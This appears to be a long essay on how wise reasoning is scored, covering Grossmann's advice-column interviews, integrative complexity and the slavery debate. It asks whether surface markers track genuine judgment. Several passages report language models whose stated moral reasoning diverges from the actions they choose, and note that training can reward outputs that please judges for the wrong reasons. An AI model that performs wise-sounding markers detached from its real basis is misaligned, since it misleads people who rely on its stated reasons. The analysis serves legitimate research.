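# Surface markers of wise reasoning and genuine wise judgment

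## What is scored as wise reasoning, and what a score can show

Psychologists use the term "wise reasoning" for a set of strategies for thinking about hard social problems: admitting the limits of one's knowledge, recognising that things are uncertain and may change, considering other people's points of view, and searching for a compromise. Researchers often measure it by asking people about a dilemma and scoring their answers for signs of these strategies. They hope the signs correlate with wise judgment, which means reliably reaching good conclusions and actions on hard, value-laden problems because one understands them. Other researchers now look for the same signs in the output of language models, and one proposal would use them to specify extrapolated volition, or what humanity would want after idealized reflection. These uses all depend on how closely the signs correlate with wise judgment,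 and on whether they still do when someone has a reason to produce the signs.

*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) discusses a letter to the advice columnist Abigail Van Buren. A woman complains that her husband plays political news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses. Suppose two advisers both reply that they cannot be sure of the husband's motives, that the habit may fade after the election, that the friends may see it differently, and that the couple should look for an arrangement that suits everyone. A rater with a checklist could well give both replies the same mark, even if one adviser noticed that the husband had already refused and chose each remark with that in mind, while the other writes this sort of reply to every letter.

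### How researchers came to score reasoning

Problems like the woman's have no answer key. Grossmann and Brienza call them ill-structured because their goals conflict or are unclear, some of the facts are missing, and no formula yields the solution. Judith Glück, a psychologist who has studied wisdom for over twenty years, remarks in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020) that researchers would seem to need a lot of wisdom themselves to know what a wise solution to a truly complex problem is. Scoring the reasoning instead of the advice avoids this difficulty, because a rater can check whether an answer mentions a second point of view without knowing which point of view is right.

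The scoring goes back to work that Paul Baltes, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, began in the 1980s, according to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?* (2026). Baltes had people think aloud about invented dilemmas, such as how to counsel a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. His team scored each response from 0 to 7 on five criteria: knowledge about life and human nature, strategies for handling life's challenges, understanding that people hold different values, awareness that priorities shift with context, and tolerance of uncertainty. The first two criteria measure the speaker's knowledge. Grossmann and Brienza build on Baltes's scheme but deliberately separate factual knowledge from the strategies people use to work through a dilemma. This gives a cleaner measure of the strategies, but presumably also makes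 it easier for someone who knows little about the problem to score well.

A coded response is an open-ended answer that trained raters score against criteria fixed in advance. In *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, for instance, participants gave advice on video, and two trained undergraduates rated the transcripts for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. The raters agreed well (a reliability coefficient above 0.82 on every criterion), and the researchers added the ratings into a total. The students were agreeing about surface markers, which are features of what someone says or writes, such as a hedge or a list of viewpoints, that people take as signs of wise reasoning. High agreement means that two raters see the same hedge, but it doesn't show why the speaker hedged.

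Questionnaires are cheaper, but they rely on people to judge themselves. Wisdom involves humility, so wise people may rate themselves too low and foolish people too high. Justin Brienza and colleagues developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, whose 21 items ask about reasoning in a particular situation, such as whether people considered the other person's perspective or examined whether their own view might be wrong. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026) reports the developers' finding that scores correlated at 0.48 over two years, and at only 0.19 to 0.39 with other measures of wisdom. Squaring the latter correlations shows that the scale shares about 4% to 15% of its variance with instruments meant to measure much the same thing.

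*Wisdom reconsidered* followed 499 North American adults for a year as they reflected on bad experiences and rated their own use of humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective-taking and search for compromise. A model that treats these as separate features influencing one another fitted the data better than models with an underlying trait. If that model is right, two people with the same total score may have little in common, and the total cannot show how wise a person is, even when every rating in it is accurate.

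### The components of perspectival metacognition

Metacognition is thinking about and steering one's own thinking. In 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues surveyed wisdom researchers and proposed a "common wisdom model" based on moral aspirations and "perspectival metacognition". Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, quote the model's short definition of wisdom as "morally-grounded application of meta-cognition to reasoning and problem-solving". According to a University of Waterloo release, the moral part covers shared humanity, the common good and the pursuit of truth.

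*Notes on Wisdom* lists what each of the four metacognitive components is supposed to do. Adapting to context directs behavior toward one's goals. Considering diverse perspectives brings foresight and long-term thinking. Balancing viewpoints lets the reasoner entertain and integrate opposites, and epistemic humility helps the reasoner see through illusions and understand their own limits.

Grossmann also co-wrote a newer, more detailed version with several AI researchers, *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). It starts with the ways people already have to produce an answer, which it calls object-level strategies: rules of thumb, stories about how things usually go, and formal procedures such as a risk score. These strategies conflict ("look before you leap" against "he who hesitates is lost"), need information that may be missing, and break down in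 unusual conditions. Using them therefore requires finding the inputs, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking whether the result is sensible. Perspectival metacognition is the set of skills that helps with those tasks by managing and integrating several perspectives, including one's own. The list now has six components. The last column below adds the kind of wording a rater might pick up.

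| Component | What the reasoner does | What it is good for | Typical surface marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Keeps track of what one knows and does not know | Noticing that the usual strategy does not apply | "I may not have the whole picture" |
| Scenario flexibility | Considers different ways events could unfold | Preparing for outcomes one does not expect | A list of possible outcomes |
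| Context adaptability | Identifies what makes this case like or unlike others | Choosing between strategies that conflict | "It depends on the circumstances" |
| Epistemic deference | Accepts the view of someone who knows more | Using expertise one lacks | "I would ask a specialist" |
| Perspective seeking | Draws on several people's views | Getting the information a strategy needs | "From his point of view..." |
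| Viewpoint balancing | Recognises and integrates conflicting interests | Checking that an outcome is acceptable | A proposed compromise |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate several of the components with one example. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms (humility). She calls in a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits the value of the colleague's expertise (context adaptability), and then adopts the colleague's view (deference). Each step changes what she does next. If Daphne had said "I could be wrong, of course" and then prescribed the usual treatment, she would have shown a surface marker of humility without the component itself.

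### How the marker and the judgment come apart

Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone produces on a given occasion. Performance can understate or overstate competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, discusses cases where it understates competence because superficial constraints keep someone from showing what they know. Glück's own case is harder to classify. She writes that she can answer a difficult life problem in a way raters would probably score as wise, yet in some family conflicts and endless meetings she yells and slams doors, or would like to. Her explanation is that dealing with one's own anger is part of wise behavior, and a fictitious problem about a fictitious person hardly calls on it. The high score would then accurately measure something narrower than wisdom. One could also say that she has the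 competence but stress interferes with it.

Performance can also overstate competence, most simply when someone imitates without understanding. People learn the phrases of a thoughtful profession before they learn its way of thinking. Haas and colleagues call this worry about language models the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Johnson and colleagues give a reason to expect facsimiles. Typical training adjusts a model according to its outputs without considering the reasoning behind them, so an output may please a human judge "for the wrong reasons".

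Deliberately displaying wisdom for an audience, by contrast, takes some understanding, at least of the audience. A candidate in a job interview knows that "I always try to see both sides" goes down well. People can answer questionnaires in the same way, and *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* notes that this matters especially for wisdom, since humility and freedom from bias are central to what the scales are meant to measure. Someone who does this may be quite capable of taking perspectives. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, observe that if the two parts of the common model are independent, someone high in perspectival metacognition and low in moral aspirations would be a Machiavellian manipulator. Such a person could score very well.

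Finally, someone may use the strategies sincerely and still judge badly. Lees and Young criticise the common model for leaving out theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people think and feel. They argue that people differ less in whether they use that capacity than in how accurately they use it. People project their own attitudes onto others, rely on stereotypes and assume the worst, and can do so even while earnestly trying to see the other side. In 2020 Lees and Young knew of no research that directly examined whether people with high wisdom scores read others more accurately. A strategy may also be wrong for the case. Willa, another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, usually tells her quarrelling children to compromise over money, but would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. A parent who kept balancing interests in that situation would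 be giving bad advice despite showing a marker of wise reasoning. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) reports that researchers have begun to study when features of wisdom are maladaptive.

### What would count as evidence of the ability

Willa's case suggests testing whether advice fits the situation. A tester could give an adviser two versions of the family quarrel, one between equals and one in which a sibling exploits the other, and see whether the call for compromise disappears from the second. Grossmann complains that questionnaires without context cannot detect this. Within a single answer, specificity is a clue. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* points out that recognising the limits of one's knowledge takes attention to the details of the issue as well as a general sense of what one knows. "I don't know what he said when you asked him to stop"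 is therefore better evidence than "I may not know everything", which fits any letter.

Judging fit requires someone to say when compromise is wrong, a difficulty researchers avoided by scoring the form. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that tests of moral competence should not rely on a human standard of correctness, because such a standard does not carry over to settings where people's values differ. This objection is weaker in extreme cases like the exploited sibling. It seems right in intermediate cases, where a test of fit will partly measure agreement with the tester.

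Another kind of evidence is whether a stated reason affects the decision. If the friends' discomfort is really one of the adviser's reasons, learning that the friends love the clips should change the advice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral reasoning that 13 language models stated with the actions they chose, and found that some justified choices at the lower stages of a scale of moral development with reasoning from the upper stages. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging the specific steps of a model's argument, expecting imitated reasoning to fail under such detailed questions. A good debater might answer them with reasons invented on the spot, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. According to the same paper, current methods for looking inside a model cannot confirm that its verdict rests on the morally relevant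 considerations.

Understanding should also produce judgments that stay the same when only the wording changes but differ when the situation changes. Johnson and colleagues want test problems that keep the structure of the published ones but change the surface content, because the published ones appear in training data. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wise reasoning varies across several days at least as much as people's averages differ from one another, so a wise person's score need not be constant across situations. Too much constancy is even suspicious. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found the models consistent across different dilemmas to a degree it describes as near-robotic and anomalous by human standards.

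These tests catch different failures. Rewording mostly catches imitation. A skilled performer will pass that test, and is more likely to be caught by checking whether a stated reason changes the decision when it should. An adviser who is sincere but mistaken passes both tests, and only how well the advice fits the situation, or how things turn out, reveals the mistake.

### When a marker is evidence

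How much a marker should change anyone's mind depends on two frequencies: how often it appears in answers that come from wise judgment, and how often it appears in answers that don't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% of wise answers and 20% of unwise ones show the marker. The ratio is 4. Someone who thought it 50% likely that an answer was wise, odds of 1 to 1, should move to 4 to 1, which is 80%. Now suppose that coaching raises the figures to 95% and 90%. The ratio drops to about 1.06, and the same observation moves a 50% belief only to about 51%. Coaching has made the marker *more* common among wise answers, so a study that looked only at wise answers would report that the marker had become a better sign.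 All the damage is in the other figure. (A missing marker still means something. Before coaching its absence takes a 50% belief down to 20%, and afterwards to 33%.)

Additional markers add less evidence when they tend to occur together. Starting from even odds, two independent markers with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. But an adviser who has learned the style supplies the hedge, the second viewpoint and the compromise together, so the other two markers add almost nothing to the first. In the study of videotaped advice, scores on the three criteria correlated closely enough for the researchers to sum them. Either a shared ability or a shared manner of speaking would produce that pattern.

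A likelihood ratio also depends on the population and conditions in which it was measured. A ratio from volunteers who had never heard of wise reasoning does not carry over to people who have read the scoring manual, or to a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including advice columns. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it, describes one way the ratio can fall. How high the ratio is for ordinary, uncoached people is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence is whether their scores predict anything besides other scores.

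## People answering advice-column dilemmas

The evidence that surface markers reflect something real in ordinary people comes largely from interviews that Igor Grossmann ran in Michigan. Participants read letters to an advice column and reports of political conflicts, then talked about what would happen next. Interviewers told them the study was about prediction, so they had little reason to try to sound wise.

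### How the interviews work

*Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010) introduced the method, and Grossmann's doctoral dissertation, *Getting Wisdom* (2012), describes it in detail. Grossmann drew households at random from the phone book of Washtenaw County, which includes well-off Ann Arbor and mostly working-class Ypsilanti, and recruited 247 adults aged 25 and over. In one session, they read three invented newspaper reports, about immigration in Tajikistan, oil on a Pacific island and a power struggle in Djibouti. Most came back within a year to discuss three real letters to "Dear Abby", and 196 gave usable answers. One letter is about siblings arguing over their parents' headstone, one is from someone whose friend demands support in her marital quarrels, and one is from a wife whose husband decides when they both go to bed.

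After each letter, the interviewer asked how the story developed and why, what the final outcome was, and what should be done. Interviewers waited through long silences without prompting. They also said that researchers had contacted the people in the letters and would compare the answers with what really happened. In the method's technical manual, *Wise reasoning*, Grossmann (2012) tells interviewers to be "very convincing" if participants have questions. A participant who wanted to impress would probably have tried to sound like a good forecaster rather than say "I don't know these people."

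Two raters, who did not know the participants' age, gender or social class, then marked each transcript from 1 to 3 on six features. Five cover the strategies already described, with separate marks for expecting change and for allowing for several outcomes. The sixth is predicting that the conflict will end, or saying that it is important to end it. The manual recommends one to two months of training, with practice on 40 to 50 stories, until raters reach a kappa of at least 0.65. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

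### One letter, two answers

In the headstone letter, Ralph's wife explains that his parents died six years ago and have no headstone. His sister Dawn has chosen one, written the epitaph and ordered it without consulting her brothers, Ralph and Curt. She expects them to pay their share. The wife thinks they shouldn't have to, but knows she will face endless complaints if they refuse.

Here is a low-scoring answer, invented for illustration:

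> The brothers refused to pay. She ordered it, so it's her bill. That's how it goes when people spend other people's money. They're still fighting about it. The wife should just say no.

And here is an invented high-scoring answer:

> It depends on details missing from the letter, like what the stone cost and whether the brothers can afford it. Dawn is probably thinking, I've carried this for six years and nobody helped me. Ralph is thinking, I'd have paid for something plainer if you had asked. They might split it three ways, or the brothers might pay what a simple stone would cost, or Curt might pay and Ralph might not. My guess is they compromise on a smaller share and the quarrel ends there. The wife should let the three of them work it out.

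Under the manual's rules, raters would probably mark them as follows (with 3 as the high score throughout):

| Feature | Low-scoring answer | High-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | 1: states the outcome as fact | 3: says what information is missing |
| Perspectives | 1: describes everyone from outside | 3: speaks as Dawn and as Ralph |
| Several outcomes | 1: gives one | 3: gives three |
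| Compromise | 1: never raises it | 3: predicts a smaller share |
| Change | 1: the same fight goes on | 3: the siblings reach an agreement |
| Resolution | 1: no end in sight | 3: the quarrel ends |

Real answers were much closer to the first. Even participants with postgraduate degrees averaged only about 1.6 to 1.7 across the six features. Few people scored high, which makes the markers more useful as evidence.

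Some of the rules are rather generous, though. A participant who predicts that the family "will not compromise" gets full marks for compromise because they have at least considered it. Raters judge perspective-taking partly by first-person wording, and one of the manual's top-scoring examples is a participant who speaks as the brothers, saying "We're not paying you back." The manual also uses one real answer, in which the siblings compromise and the family comes together, as a model of compromise, change and resolution, so a single idea can earn half the marks.

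These rules are easy to abuse. Suppose someone says, "No idea, I don't know them. Maybe they pay, maybe they don't, maybe one does. I'd be like, I never asked for this, we're not paying. They'll never compromise." That answer could score very well on four of the six features, even though it is useless to the wife. But the people interviewed had never seen the manual, so they had no reason to talk like this.

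Grossmann also checked whether outsiders would call the high-scoring answers wise. He recruited 141 members of a wisdom research network, mostly academics, with some executives and consultants. Each read four answers to one story, two from participants who scored well above average and two from participants who scored well below. For five of the six stories, the experts ranked the high-scoring answers as wiser. Many of them study wisdom, so they may partly have been recognising their own field's markers.

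The exception was the bedtime letter, where the experts showed no preference. Only 28 of them judged it, so this may be chance. But the husband gets upset whenever his wife wants to choose her own bedtime, and a reader who sees him as controlling may find a blunt prediction of divorce at least as wise as a hopeful search for compromise. If so, the experts recognized that compromise is sometimes bad advice, which the scoring doesn't take into account.

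### What the scores predict

Grossmann compared the scores with several measures of how participants' lives were going. The table gives standardized coefficients. A value of 0.33 means people one standard deviation higher in wise reasoning were a third of a standard deviation better off on that outcome. The last column adjusts for education, occupation, income and health, and each adjusted figure is based on between 144 and 222 people.

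| Outcome | How Grossmann measured it | Alone | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less brooding | Four questionnaire items | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Less negative emotion | Reports on ten recent everyday events | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Better relationships | Supportive people in one's life relative to annoying ones | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| More positive wording | Word counts in the participant's narratives | 0.19 | 0.19 |
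| Life satisfaction | One question | 0.17 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| More positive emotion | Reports on the same ten events | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

These effects are modest. For brooding, adding the wise-reasoning score to the other predictors raised the share of variance explained from 10% to 20%, and for the other outcomes with a positive coefficient it added three to six percentage points. Intelligence test scores had correlations with the same outcomes that averaged about zero, with one clear exception: people with more verbal knowledge reported less positive emotion. *A route to well-being* (2013), the published version of the study, reports that the link with wise reasoning remains after adjusting for verbal ability and several personality traits. If the markers were merely a sign of being clever or articulate, wise-reasoning scores should have shown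 a pattern of correlations similar to that of the intelligence tests.

People do not seem to acquire these markers at university. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) reanalysed the interviews of 199 participants. After adjustment for cognitive ability and the number of words spoken, people who had never attended college scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the advice-column letters than everyone else. Education made no significant difference to scores on the newspaper reports.

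All these results are correlations. People who brood less may simply find it easier to imagine a quarrel ending well. The result for positive wording is partly circular, since Grossmann counted the words in participants' own accounts of the conflicts, and predicting that a family will reconcile tends to raise both the wisdom score and the count of positive words. Longer answers also scored higher, and the adjusted figures in the table do not account for length. The link between wise reasoning and overall well-being was 0.37 among older adults, 0.18 among the middle-aged and −0.01 among younger adults. Grossmann also found that people with higher scores were more likely to be alive five years later, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.10) until he adjusted for health and social position.

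Results from other measures of wisdom are less consistent. Grossmann notes that two earlier studies using Baltes's test had different results. In one, higher scorers were more satisfied with life but no different emotionally. In the other, higher scorers had weaker emotional responses in general. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes an interview about people's strengths and weaknesses as a friend, in which scores for wisdom about oneself had zero correlation with well-being. Well-being is also only an indirect test of judgment, because a wise decision, such as looking after a difficult parent, can make someone miserable.

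A participant's score for a given feature on one letter correlated only weakly with their score for the same feature on another letter, averaging 0.10 to 0.29 depending on the feature. *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. How wisely someone reasoned about a particular problem predicted more forgiveness and more positive emotions, but their general level of wise reasoning predicted very little. The markers therefore seem to reflect how someone is handling a particular problem more than whether they are a wise person. They can still help someone decide whether to take a piece of advice, but they are a poor basis for trusting the adviser with the next problem.

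### What the experiments add

Experiments can show whether changing how people think changes their scores. In two experiments reported in the dissertation, Grossmann cued some participants to consider events from a distance, as an observer might. These participants reasoned more wisely than the others and were more open to diverse viewpoints. Grossmann and Kross found that people reason less wisely about conflicts in their own close relationships than about other people's, and that taking a distanced view removes the gap. If the scores reflected only a fixed manner of speaking, they would not change in these ways. The instruction may still mostly change how people talk, so studies should also measure what they do.

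Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, observed decisions about real money. They recruited participants online for a public goods game, in which four strangers each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. For each cent contributed, the giver loses half a cent and each of the others gains half a cent. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 80 cents. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with a dollar and the others with 60 cents. Earlier research had found that people who think longer tend to give less.

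In the first study, with 634 participants, the researchers randomly told some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds, and gave a third group no time limit. They measured wise reasoning with a 22-item questionnaire about a recent conflict with a friend, not by coding open-ended answers. Among people told to wait, those with higher scores gave more. Scores were unrelated to giving in the other two groups. Because the researchers did not randomly assign wise reasoning, high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways that affect what they do with extra time.

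The next two studies manipulated how people reasoned. In one, 547 people thought about their decision either in the first person or in the third person, using their own name. Slower deciders gave less when using the first person, but not significantly less when using the third person. In the final study, 464 people saw a banner reading either "bird's-eye view" or "here and now" at the top of each page, and the pattern was the same. Both studies assigned the viewpoint at random, but the key comparison still relied on how long people chose to think. The final study also told some people, selected at random, to wait, and this instruction had no significant effect on giving under either banner.

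Lees and Young cite these experiments as evidence that inducing perspectival metacognition increases cooperation, but the experiments showed only that an observer's viewpoint removed the usual link between longer thinking and smaller contributions. The effects were small to moderate (0.17 to 0.44 standard deviations), and no one scored open-ended answers for markers. The studies support the idea that one of the strategies behind the markers can affect behavior, if one accepts that giving money to anonymous strangers in a single round is wise.

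### Whether an answer can be wise when its author is not

Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, objected to testing wisdom this way in *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System* (2004). Ardelt was criticizing Baltes's think-aloud test, but the objection also applies to Grossmann's interviews, which ask people to comment on a stranger's problem too. Ardelt argued that wisdom becomes intellectual knowledge once it is written down, because anyone can read and repeat the words without being changed by them. It becomes wisdom again when a person realizes it in their own life, which for Ardelt involves a desire to understand life as it is, a willingness to look at oneself from several perspectives, and compassion for others. Ardelt concluded that a test that rewards expert-sounding answers measures what people know *about* living well, and that researchers should look for wise people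 instead. Ardelt had developed a questionnaire for that purpose.

Baltes and Ute Kunzmann replied the same year in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*. They distinguished wisdom as a body of knowledge and judgment about how to live from the wisdom found in particular people. Cultures build up this knowledge over generations and preserve it in things like proverbs and religious texts, and no individual possesses all of it. On this view, it makes sense to ask how close an answer comes to the ideal, and to study separately what kind of person produces such answers and how they live. Baltes and Kunzmann also doubted that a questionnaire about one's own personality was a good way to measure wisdom, whereas a think-aloud test at least makes people demonstrate something.

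If the question is whether a high score shows wise judgment in the person, Ardelt seems to have the better of this, and the reply half concedes it. If answers and lives need separate study, then a good answer does not establish that its author judges well. Grossmann and Kross's gap between other people's conflicts and one's own is just what Ardelt's view would predict, and an advice-column test examines people on the easier side of it. Character may matter here as well. Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Value Virtue Show Wiser Reasoning* describes a study of 267 students who rated how useful wise-reasoning strategies would be for a conflict. They generally rated the strategies as more useful for a friend's conflict than for their own, but the more a student wanted to pursue virtue, the more useful they found them for their own. (These are ratings of usefulness, and the students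 may not have used the strategies.)

However, Ardelt's argument does not show that the scores capture only intellectual knowledge. Someone who had merely learned what wise people say would have no obvious reason to brood less or get on better with others. The proposed remedy also asks people to judge themselves, which is the weakness described in the previous section. Brienza, Kung and colleagues prefer to ask people about concrete situations, arguing in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* that the major wisdom tests appear biased.

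Baltes and Kunzmann's distinction is still useful for judging a single piece of advice. An answer may contain good sense whether a person or a language model wrote it, and Robson, in *Dear AI*, describes language models' answers to the same letters as roughly on a par with people's. But knowing a proverb isn't the same as knowing when to apply it, and someone still has to notice whether the situation calls for patience or for leaving.

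### Getting other people right

Noticing what kind of case it is often means working out what the people involved think and feel, and Lees and Young criticize the common wisdom model for leaving this out. The model's proponents deliberately exclude theory of mind, citing preliminary evidence that the perspective-taking wisdom researchers study is a separate process. Lees and Young respond with one of the proponents' own examples, in which someone carrying the rings to a wedding can get there in time only by stealing a train ticket from a distracted passenger who looks rich. According to the proponents, an unwise person would only apply the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one would also consider loyalty to the couple.

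The wiser person might have come to think of loyalty by imagining the friend's reaction, wondering what someone else would do, or remembering how people responded to an earlier disloyal act. Lees and Young point out that each of these takes an understanding of other minds. The only alternative they can find is that the person learned about loyalty from a book or a teacher, which looks a lot like the rule-following that the example treats as unwise. Their argument probably goes too far, because someone can remember having made a promise without imagining anybody's feelings. But it is hard to see how a person could give good advice about a family quarrel without imagining how the people involved feel.

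The objection is stronger against the scoring than against the definition. A participant who says what Ralph is thinking gets credit for perspective-taking whether or not Ralph would think it. Correlations with other tests don't settle the matter. Brienza and Grossmann describe wise reasoning as only weakly related to empathy and perspective-taking, while Lees and Young cite studies in which perspective-taking is among the largest correlates of wisdom and humility scales. Both claims concern people's general tendency to take perspectives, not how accurately they do it.

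Grossmann's interviews came close to testing accuracy. Participants believed that researchers knew how each quarrel had turned out and would check their predictions, but none of the six marks depends on whether the predictions were right. If researchers had real outcomes for the letters, they could test whether people who readily speak as Dawn and Ralph are better than others at predicting what the two will do.

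## Two older tests that score the form of an argument

Grossmann's raters gave credit for proposing a compromise without judging whether it was a good one. Two older measures have the same limitation. Integrative complexity rates how far a text distinguishes viewpoints and connects them, and the Defining Issues Test measures which considerations people choose as most important in a moral dilemma. Researchers have tried both on harder cases than the wisdom interviews. They have scored the complexity of politicians on every side of the American slavery debate and repeatedly asked people to fake their answers on the Defining Issues Test.

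### Scoring complexity

Integrative complexity has two parts. Differentiation means recognizing more than one side or dimension of an issue, and integration means connecting them, for example by explaining how one limits the other. Trained coders usually score one paragraph at a time, on a scale from 1 to 7. The invented passages below are about closing a town's main street to cars.

| Score | What the coder finds | Example |
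|---|---|---|
| 1 | One viewpoint | "Close it. Cars are noisy and dangerous, and the people complaining just want to park outside the bakery." |
| 3 | Several viewpoints, left unconnected | "Walkers would be safer. On the other hand, shops would lose customers who drive." |
| 5 | Viewpoints connected | "The more of the street we close, the safer it gets and the fewer drivers reach the shops, so we have to decide how much trade a safer street is worth." |
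| 7 | Connections fitted into a larger system | "How much trade we lose depends on the buses, and the buses only pay once people stop driving. A closure that hurts shops this year could help them in three, so the council should plan the street, the buses and the rents together." |

Coders use 2, 4 and 6 for passages that only hint at the next level up.

Scorers don't check whether a speaker's facts or conclusions are right. The last passage would still score 7 if the town had no buses, and the first speaker would still score 1 if the street were so dangerous that the council should obviously close it. *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, by Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, starts from the premise that thought lies behind what people say and write, so researchers can study it indirectly through texts. They can therefore score people who have died or would never agree to an interview.

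Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, compared messages between governments in the 1914 crisis, which ended in a world war, with messages from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. The 1914 messages scored lower on complexity. Two crises are too few to show that complex thinking keeps the peace, and leaders who have already decided to fight may stop writing about the other side's interests.

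### The slavery debate

Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994), in *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America*, scored how complex the reasoning was in statements by prominent Americans before the Civil War. They sorted the speakers into four groups. Abolitionists wanted to end slavery everywhere. Free-soil Republicans would tolerate it in the Southern states but keep it out of new territories. Buchanan Democrats would also permit it in the territories, and the fourth group defended slavery as an institution. The two middle groups reasoned in more complex ways than the abolitionists or slavery's defenders.

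Three invented statements show why. An abolitionist might say, "Slavery is a sin. No law can make it right, and it must end now." That has one viewpoint and scores 1. A free-soil Republican might say, "Slavery is an evil, and so is the breakup of the Union. If Congress keeps slavery where it is, we can contain the first without bringing on the second." That connects two concerns and would probably score about 5. A Buchanan Democrat might say, "The North hates slavery and the South depends on it. If settlers in each territory decide for themselves, neither section can impose its will on the other, and the Union survives." That would probably also score about 5, even though the settlers who decide don't include the people they would enslave.

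Tetlock explains this with the value pluralism model, which holds that people reason in complex ways when an issue sets two values against each other and they care about both to a similar degree. If one value clearly matters more to them, they can let it decide the issue. A politician who cared about slavery's cruelty but also about the Union, states' rights and slaveholders' property had much more to balance than an abolitionist who gave slaveholders' property no weight. On this account, the score reflects how torn someone was. Whether they should have been torn is a moral question, and the abolitionists had the better answer on slavery.

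A moderate, such as a free-soil Republican, might have thought that abolition had no chance in Congress and that slavery would die out if it could not expand. That could be good judgment about how to end slavery, and it takes more than one step of reasoning. But the Buchanan Democrats, who were willing to let slavery spread, also scored higher than the abolitionists. The scores therefore couldn't distinguish a patient opponent of slavery from someone willing to accommodate it, or an abolitionist from a slaveholder's apologist.

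A similar pattern appeared long after the 1850s, when Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons for complexity. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives, with extreme socialists and extreme conservatives at the bottom. The differences remained after Tetlock controlled for various beliefs and attitudes. Here too, the score had more to do with people's political position than with whether they were right, since moderate socialists and moderate conservatives disagreed on many issues and could hardly all have been right.

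### Complex talk for an audience

The interviews with members of Parliament were confidential, so the politicians had less reason to tailor their answers to voters. Most political texts come from people with an audience in mind, and Tetlock had already found that complexity depends on the audience. *Pre- to Postelection Shifts in Presidential Rhetoric* (1981) compared the complexity of what twentieth-century American presidents said before and after taking office. Tetlock tested two explanations for why their statements might become more complex. One was that presidents learn how complicated government is, which should produce a gradual increase. The other was that candidates simplify to win votes and presidents add qualifications to justify unpopular decisions, which should produce an abrupt one.

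It was abrupt. Complexity rose sharply right after inauguration, did not keep rising with time in office, and fell again in years when presidents ran for reelection. A president presumably doesn't understand less about the economy in the fourth year than in the third. So a simple speech may come from someone who sees the complications perfectly well, and a complex one may come from someone who needs cover. (Presidents also have speechwriters, which makes it even harder to say whose thinking the coders are scoring.)

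In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock produced a similar change on purpose. Participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues before stating a position. Some believed their answers were anonymous, and others expected to justify themselves to someone. Those who knew whether this person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views toward the person's. Those who didn't know the person's views wrote more complex thoughts.

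Tetlock thought that people who might face objections from any direction start criticizing their own ideas in advance. That would be real thinking, and probably an improvement. But a person who wants to avoid offending a stranger also has reason to mention both sides and commit to neither, and would write much the same paragraph.

Researchers who use the measure can reply that they never meant it to grade the quality of an argument. Peter Suedfeld's review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), describes integrative complexity as a measure of the structure behind someone's thinking in a specific situation, and distinguishes it from a stable personal trait. The slavery study, which used the measure, doesn't discredit it, because how complex an argument is doesn't determine whether it is morally right.

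I think this defense works — for integrative complexity.

Wisdom researchers can't use it, because they do offer the features they score as signs of good reasoning. Two of the features that Grossmann's raters score, considering perspectives and searching for compromise, closely resemble differentiation and integration. In the slavery debate, a rater looking for compromise would have found plenty among people willing to let slavery spread.

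### The Defining Issues Test

The Defining Issues Test was meant to grade quality from the start. It builds on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought moral reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* (Kunka, 1985) summarizes the stages. At the first two, people think about punishment and mutual self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, which Kohlberg called conventional, they think about personal relationships and then the good of society as a whole. At stages 5 and 6, called postconventional or principled, they judge a society's laws by more basic standards, such as overall welfare or universal principles of justice. Kohlberg held that each stage resolves moral conflicts better than the one before.

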